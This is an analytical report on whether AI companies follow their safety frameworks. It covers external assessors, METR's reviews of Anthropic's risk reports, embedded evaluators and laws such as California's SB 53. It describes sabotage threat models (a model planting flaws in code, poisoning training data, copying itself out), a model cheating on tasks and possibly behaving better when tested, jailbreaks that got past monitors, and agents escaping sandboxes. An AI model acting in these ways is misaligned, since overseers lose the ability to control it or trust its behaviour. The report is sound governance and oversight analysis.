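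Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is consistent with their other findings. This commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. Only two other companies scored above zero, and they must have earned one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

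The gap between provenance and weight security is probably due more to differences in visibility than to differences in effort. A label on an image is useful only if people can see it, whereas a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves much.

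This study is only indirect evidence about frameworks. Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, which does not establish a breach. A point does not prove full compliance either, because companies got credit for positive steps even when their other conduct undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

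The promises also differed from those in safety frameworks, because most were unconditional and involved no capability threshold or duty to delay a model. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, aren't on METR's list of companies with frameworks. The evidence also ends in 2024, before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI first launched a model it treated as High in biology.

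The study is more useful as evidence that vague commitments are hard to judge. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). If each gave a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on roughly half by chance, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason for the disagreements. Phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" left even careful readers with the same evidence unsure whether a company had done what it promised.

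### When companies did activate safeguards

There is also good evidence that companies sometimes act as their frameworks require. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protection of new models when they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The companies reported tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

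GPT-5.3-Codex is also partly evidence of adherence. OpenAI left the safeguards against misalignment unfinished, but it put several safeguards against misuse in place. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, ran automatic monitors over prompts and answers, and tracked accounts that repeatedly caused concern. Users who often needed the more dangerous abilities had to verify their identity.

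OpenAI also published evidence of weaknesses in these safeguards. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours on one of the monitors and found six prompts that got past it on all six test requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, when it could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI still judged that it had minimised the risk sufficiently, partly because anyone who got past the monitor could lose their account. It clearly activated the safeguards it had promised, but whether they were strong enough to meet its standard is again a matter of judgement.

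These cases probably make adherence look better than it is. A company that declares that a model may have crossed a threshold announces the new safeguards, but if it wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, outsiders may see no sign of the mistake. Karnofsky's description of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that a company is more likely to make this mistake than to wrongly declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

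It is also hard to tell whether a company acted because of its framework or because of outside pressure.

| Case | Did the framework call for it? | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI | Public concern and the example of competitors, but SB 53 was not yet in force |
| Misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | SB 53 had been in force since January |
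| OpenAI's slowdown in training, August 2026 | Only in part | The Hugging Face attack was public |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, if OpenAI found its safeguards insufficient | The Hugging Face attack, a second escape and the Midas Project's complaint |

The framework is the best explanation for the biological safeguards, particularly at Anthropic. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases called for ASL-3 safeguards, and the company activated them even though California could not yet have fined it for breaking the rule. But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month, so it followed the rule only after making the rule somewhat easier to satisfy.

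By February 2026, a company that ignored its framework in California risked a fine as well as criticism, so the effect of OpenAI's own rules on its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex can't be separated from the effect of legal pressure. The choice of safeguards is still informative, because OpenAI activated those that applied to customers, whose use of the model outsiders could easily see, but interpreted its framework so that it didn't have to activate those that applied to its own staff, whose use was mostly invisible.

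GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. OpenAI held back this successor to Astra in September 2026 and said in November that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that faithfully followed the Preparedness Framework could have made the same decision. OpenAI also gave up a release while its competitors continued to launch models.

But after the Hugging Face attack and the escape of 20 September, OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful even without a framework. A third incident involving a newly released model could have damaged its reputation far more than a delay. OpenAI's explanation refers to its standards in general and does not identify a threshold or safeguard in the Preparedness Framework that the model failed to meet. Companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model, so outsiders also lack the test results needed to check the decision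 against the framework.

A better test of the framework would be whether a company holds back a model when no recent scandal has made caution the commercially safer choice. The closest examples are from 2025, when companies added biological safeguards to their models but still released them.

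## Who checks, and what they are allowed to see

Many disputes over adherence stay open because only the company has the records that would settle them, such as the date of a test or the reasons an executive gave for approving a launch. External assessors sometimes get to see these records. How far the public should rely on their verdict depends on how independent they are, and four questions help to judge that:

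1. Who chooses the assessor? A company can pick someone it expects to be lenient and avoid inviting a harsh critic twice.
2. Who pays? An assessor that lives on the company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy.
3. What may the assessor see? A company that selects the evidence can steer an assessor towards a favourable answer without lying.
4. Who controls publication? The company can fix a problem it keeps secret, but the public can't hold it to account for one.

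An assessor is independent to the extent that the company doesn't control the answers.

| Assessor | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public documents | The reader | The reader or donors | Published documents and released models | The reader |
| Invited reviewer | Usually the company | The company or the reviewer's donors | Documents, models or data that the company shares | The reviewer, but the company can often redact |
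| Embedded assessor | The company | The company or the assessor's donors | Internal systems and staff within an agreed scope | The assessor, but the company can redact |
| Government institute | The government, with the company's consent | Taxpayers | Models that the company shares early | Depends on the agreement |

Assessors who rely on public documents have the most freedom but see the least evidence. They can ask any question and publish any answer, but they can't fill gaps in what a company discloses. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired the training data for two of its models. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet and partner companies.

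### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, estimating the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, including the model planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

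For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and a draft of its own internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own tests of the model. METR thought publishing the five passages would not have helped the public much, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

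| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the analysis |
| Each of the eight routes adds little risk | Agrees on five and mostly agrees on three |
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Agrees |
| Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Agrees |
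| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the analysis |

METR mainly doubted the alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have recognised them as artificial and behaved better than usual, and Anthropic had not analysed this possibility in depth. METR had also seen the model cheat in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had checked the two models differently. If the alignment tests missed this kind of behaviour, they might also have missed something more serious. The three routes on which METR only mostly agreed all depended on these tests.

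METR's second objection was to the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. At first, however, three had called it likely and two already possible. All five were less positive after Anthropic contacted them again.

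The same survey was also the main evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its conversations with the five employees, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

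The questions exposed a flaw that readers of the Risk Report could not have seen. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", although 40% is far from very low. METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and METR (2026) considered it a significant issue.

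METR also had a more basic objection to the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research without it, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

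These reviews are good evidence that invited reviewers can find errors that public readers would miss. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic was justified in releasing the model when it did, because METR's agreement depended partly on months of harmless public use, which had not yet happened when Anthropic made the decision.

### Who controlled what METR could publish

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact confidential details from both reviews. It could also veto publication, a power METR wants to remove from future reviews. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only change it obtained was vaguer wording on one minor point in the sabotage review. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, since a milder review is more likely to be published. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared.

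METR published two versions of each review because Anthropic revised or planned to revise its documents in response to criticism. The changes to the Sabotage Risk Report allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original version. That makes sense for anyone judging Anthropic's own analysis, since the report was revised with METR's help.

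METR got better publication terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought. According to METR's account in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

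METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic involved deeper access but heavier redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

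That estimate matters for Anthropic's framework because its July threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. But METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the doubling is uncertain. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

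Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger METR was studying. But withholding it also prevents the public from verifying whether an important condition in Anthropic's framework has been met. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

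METR has also tested the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and, together with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. For the OpenAI test, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Short tests before release and government institutes

An outside test before release can inform the decision to deploy, but assessors often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

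Evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power", as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR. An evaluator that refuses may get no access at all. Some still refuse, at least in part. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed.

Government institutes don't depend on a company's money and can draw on national security expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The US center had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, in areas including hacking and chemical and biological risks, and received early access to one product. But a voluntary agreement gives an institute no power to demand access. The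 institutes' tests also mainly measure models and safeguards, so they may not show whether a company followed its own release procedure.

A company may not want to give an evaluator its model, and an evaluator may not want the company to train the model on the test questions. Technology can solve part of this problem. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff described a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

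### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier companies give them "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reported. The assessors would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the alignment of its models. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access.

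On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
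| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks could begin in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Depending on the task, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than the public or most pre-release testers can see.

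OpenAI limits which employees the assessors may talk to. If someone who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported. An employee therefore can't use this route to raise a concern confidentially. In the Hugging Face case, assessors who spoke only to the leaders of the July response might have missed the warning signs that other staff had seen in May.

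Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Formal documents usually record a decision and the official reasons for it. Messages may also show who objected, what staff knew at the time and whether they skipped a test to meet a deadline.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying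 similar questions.

Critics concluded from these terms that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi warned that the firings could discourage other employees from sharing information with assessors.

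OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims.

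The critics are right that Apollo has much less access than an employee. The lack of standards is a reason to start with a pilot, but there were no standards when OpenAI made its promise either. However, Apollo's terms on publication are better than those METR accepted from Anthropic in the spring. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

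More importantly for judging adherence, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi observed. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, because it would cover how test results inform release decisions. An assessor could find serious flaws in OpenAI's alignment tests and still not know whether the company had followed its framework.

### Anthropic's programme with Accenture

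Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, leads the work, which includes testing models and safeguards, assessing alignment and verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic described the evaluator's access as "comparable to an employee's", including the ability to follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff.

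Anthropic therefore promises a much better check on adherence than OpenAI does. But it had not settled many of the details when it announced the plan, and it acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI's programme looks narrower partly because its terms are more specific, and Anthropic's could turn out equally narrow once its terms are set.

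The choice of Accenture raises more doubts about independence than about access. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, though it believes pooled or government funding would be better in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also helps clients adopt Anthropic's products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reported that the two companies had planned to train 30,000 people on Claude, and that Accenture sells a security product built on it. An evaluation that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

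On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. An evaluator should not:

- belong to a frontier company or be under its control,
- have other significant commercial business with one, or
- accept any payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. There is no evidence that it fails the third, but an evaluator can have a financial interest in a favourable finding even if no contract rewards one.

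Anthropic may reduce the problem by using several evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that its partnership with Accenture is not exclusive, and that Anthropic was also discussing parts of the programme with METR, which would use its own funding. A second evaluator helps most if it can examine the same evidence, since Anthropic could otherwise give the most sensitive questions to the friendlier evaluator.

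### Conflicts of interest that money does not explain

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR told readers of one study that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of these companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

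Access may influence METR more than money does. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR updates, so it could afford to lose a client. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and it could do much less of its work without that access. METR also helped invent safety frameworks, which might make it reluctant to conclude that they don't work. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR called evidence inadequate and made an error public. These reviews don't read like the work of an assessor under a company's influence, though readers can see only the ones that were published.

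These personal ties would be hard to avoid completely. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. Disclosure helps readers discount a verdict, but having a funder or regulator assign assessors to companies would do more, because assessors would not need to please a company to get their next assignment.

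Anthropic already has something close to this in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an external review. When thezvi commented on the August Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested an external review of it. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report.

### Checking whether safeguards were sufficient

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, commits to having sufficient safeguards before deployment and defines "sufficient" as a filter that blocks at least 98% of dangerous requests. On 1 March it tests the filter, which blocks 99%. On 10 March it switches to a cheaper filter that blocks only 93%, and a manager writes to a colleague that there is no time to test it. Larkfield releases the model on 12 March with a system card that reports a 99% block rate.

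Every kind of assessor would need the same records to show that Larkfield broke its commitment, but they could not all get them.

| Record | Public reader | Invited reviewer | Embedded assessor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework in force on 12 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full results of the 1 March test | Only what Larkfield publishes | If Larkfield shares them | Yes, if the scope covers safeguards | If Larkfield shares them |
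| The filter's settings on 12 March | No | If Larkfield shares them | Yes, with access to code and change logs | If Larkfield shares them |
| The approval and its reasons | No | If Larkfield shares them | Yes, with access like an employee's | If Larkfield shares them |
| The manager's message | No | Unlikely | Only with access to internal messages | Unlikely |
| Tests of the released model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

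An invited reviewer who received only the 1 March results, or a government institute that tested the model in February, could honestly but mistakenly confirm that the safeguards were sufficient. Both would have assessed a filter that blocked 99% of requests, but Larkfield released a different one.

A public reader could learn more by testing the product after its release. Out of 200 dangerous requests, about two should get past a filter that blocks 99%, and about 14 should get past one that blocks 93%. A result near 14 would be strong evidence that the system card was wrong about the released product. But Larkfield could reply that it changed the filter after the release, or that the tester's requests were harder than its own. The tester couldn't disprove either explanation without the change log.

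An embedded assessor with access to the code could find the switch and prove when it happened. Under terms like OpenAI's with Apollo, the assessor could publish this because it had established the fact independently. It would probably never see the manager's message, and so might not learn that Larkfield knowingly skipped the test. It could still prove the breach without the message, because the filter blocked 93% on 12 March, below the promised 98%.

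Larkfield could make the check much easier by listing in each system card which version of the filter it tested and which version it released.

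## When a framework becomes a legal duty

If Larkfield's framework is voluntary, breaking it costs the company some reputation and perhaps some customers. Lawmakers can raise that cost without writing safety standards of their own, by attaching duties to the company's text. They can require a company to:

- publish a framework,
- follow it,
- report on what it did, or
- let an outsider audit whether it complied.

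Larkfield promised a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests and released one that blocks 93%. It would satisfy a duty to publish, since its framework is on its website, but it would break a duty to follow the framework. Under a duty to report, its false system card would also be a violation. The state might never find out, because it doesn't have Larkfield's change logs, but an auditor with access to those logs probably would.

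None of these duties requires a developer to make a strong promise. Larkfield could comply with all four even if it had promised to block only 50% of dangerous requests.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, imposes every duty on the list except the audit. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

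A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. Another of the ten is internal use, specifically including models that get around oversight. The law therefore covers more of a model's life than a framework that applies only at release.

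However, a company only has to describe its "approach" to each subject. The law sets no threshold, test or minimum safeguard. Larkfield could write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate", and it's unclear whether California could object.

California sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

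When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can include all of this in a system card. It must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

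If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, which could make it hard to tell which promises were binding on a given day. Suppose Larkfield's board deletes the 98% promise on 11 March, and Larkfield releases the model on 12 March and publishes the change on 10 April. Larkfield could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. California could reply that a company has to comply with its published framework, which still contained the promise on 12 March. California's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the wording does not settle the question.

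Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If Larkfield promises a daily check and skips it for 90 days, the maximum could be $1 million or $90 million.

The law gives a company a defence against the charge of making a false statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it provides no such defence for failing to follow a framework. The Midas Project said OpenAI breached its commitments by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, and according to Fortune (2026), those commitments were already legally binding. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading of an ambiguous sentence might excuse what it said about compliance, but wouldn't necessarily excuse the missing safeguards.

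The law also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish an employee who reports a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each complaint. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without those duties who noticed agents trading messages on a forbidden board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

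### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 follows the structure of the California and New York laws but adds an audit requirement.

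| Law | Start | Who needs a framework | Outside audit of compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
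| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | No | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois auditor must examine both the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill before the governor signed it. That version gave a company 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit. Its penalties also covered a company's failure to follow its own framework.

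This is the strongest legal check on adherence in any of the four systems, because the auditor can see records that a company would never publish. But as in most private audits, the developer hires the auditor. The auditor also measures the company against its own promises, however weak they are.

California also considered requiring audits. What appears to be an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Legislature dropped the audit requirement from the final law. Illinois companies will need auditors two years earlier than that draft proposed, and the industry still lacks agreed standards for access and reporting.

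The EU requires frameworks less directly. The AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and presumes such risks in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that signs the Code of Practice to show compliance must have a framework. If it ignores that framework, it loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the Act, but it is not automatically fined.

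The European fines can still be far larger than California's $1 million, which a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. For that company, 3% of turnover is $600 million.

### OpenAI's framework for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of these laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and, for the EU, the public summary of a longer safety and security framework. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework separate, partly to cover practices that go beyond what the law requires.

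The two documents overlap, but differ in ways that could affect what California can enforce.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Covered, though the approach is exploratory |
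| Models | No fixed computing threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions |
| Use before release | Safeguards during development for Critical models | "In some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
| Halting development | Required at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit duty |
| Notice of changes | No legal deadline in the document | Published in a log within 30 days, with reasons |

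The newer document therefore covers more risks but fewer stages. Its risk assessment rules apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but only sometimes to internal ones. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so OpenAI could argue that most of the document did not apply to it.

Keeping the two documents separate may also protect OpenAI from penalties. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its "own frontier AI framework". If that phrase means only the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI could ignore the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development without violating this part of the law. California could point out that the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments, and describes the two as explaining its practices "together". That might make the approval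 procedure legally binding, but it is a weaker basis for enforcing the duty to halt.

OpenAI would still face legal risk if it said something false about either document, because the law also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This ban could matter for one of the security measures that OpenAI listed under insider threats in the newer framework: "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This means that models run in closed environments with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI published that line in the same month that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet.

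The sentence may be true, since OpenAI did have a sandbox and "by default" allows for exceptions and failures. But a reader could take it as an assurance that the restrictions worked. Whether it was misleading would depend on what the people who approved it knew about the escapes, which only internal records can establish.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework, although safety and security staff can propose them. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. This arrangement makes sense for a compliance document, but it means that the department in charge of updating the text also has the job of limiting the company's liability.

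### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. The incentive is stronger because the law sets no minimum for most of these promises. Two equally careful companies could face different legal risks if one promised to test every month and the other promised to test "as appropriate".

OpenAI's two documents are the most direct evidence that this is happening. The company wrote a separate text for legal purposes, called it a baseline and left some of its stronger commitments in the Preparedness Framework. It published the text three months after critics first accused it of breaking SB 53. But OpenAI has not said that it wanted to limit its liability, and it may have written the separate text only for convenience. The EU and California both ask developers to cover subjects that the Preparedness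 Framework leaves out, and a single document can cover them all.

Changes at other companies don't fit the theory so well. xAI replaced firm duties with "may" in August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53. Anthropic loosened its duty to pause in February 2026, when the law was in force, but cited competition and ambiguous thresholds. There is no public evidence that either company was anticipating legal trouble, though both could have been, since lawmakers were already debating SB 53 in the summer of 2025.

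Some promises have become more specific since they became legally enforceable. Meta added numerical criteria for its safeguards in April 2026, when California could already fine it for failing to follow its framework. The figures make the framework look more precise, but Meta called them illustrative, so it is unclear whether they bind the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports also give regulators more information to use.

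California's fines are also probably too small to have a strong effect. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a certain promise and pay the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, too little to influence a company with billions in revenue. With a European fine of $600 million, the expected cost would be $60 million, and the company's lawyers would probably scrutinize the promise's wording. Investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity add to both figures.

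On this evidence, liability has probably shaped how OpenAI divides its commitments between documents but hasn't been the main cause of the wider retreat from firm promises. That could change as enforcement begins in the EU and penalties elsewhere grow. The obvious remedy is for the law to set minimum content, such as numerical thresholds or a maximum time between tests, so that a company can't reduce its liability by writing a weaker framework. Lawmakers would then have to choose the numbers, which they have so far left to the companies because the companies know more about the technology.

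### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the safety of frontier models. The state's two claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second is under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 leaves such remedies intact, so the state did not have to choose between them and the newer law.

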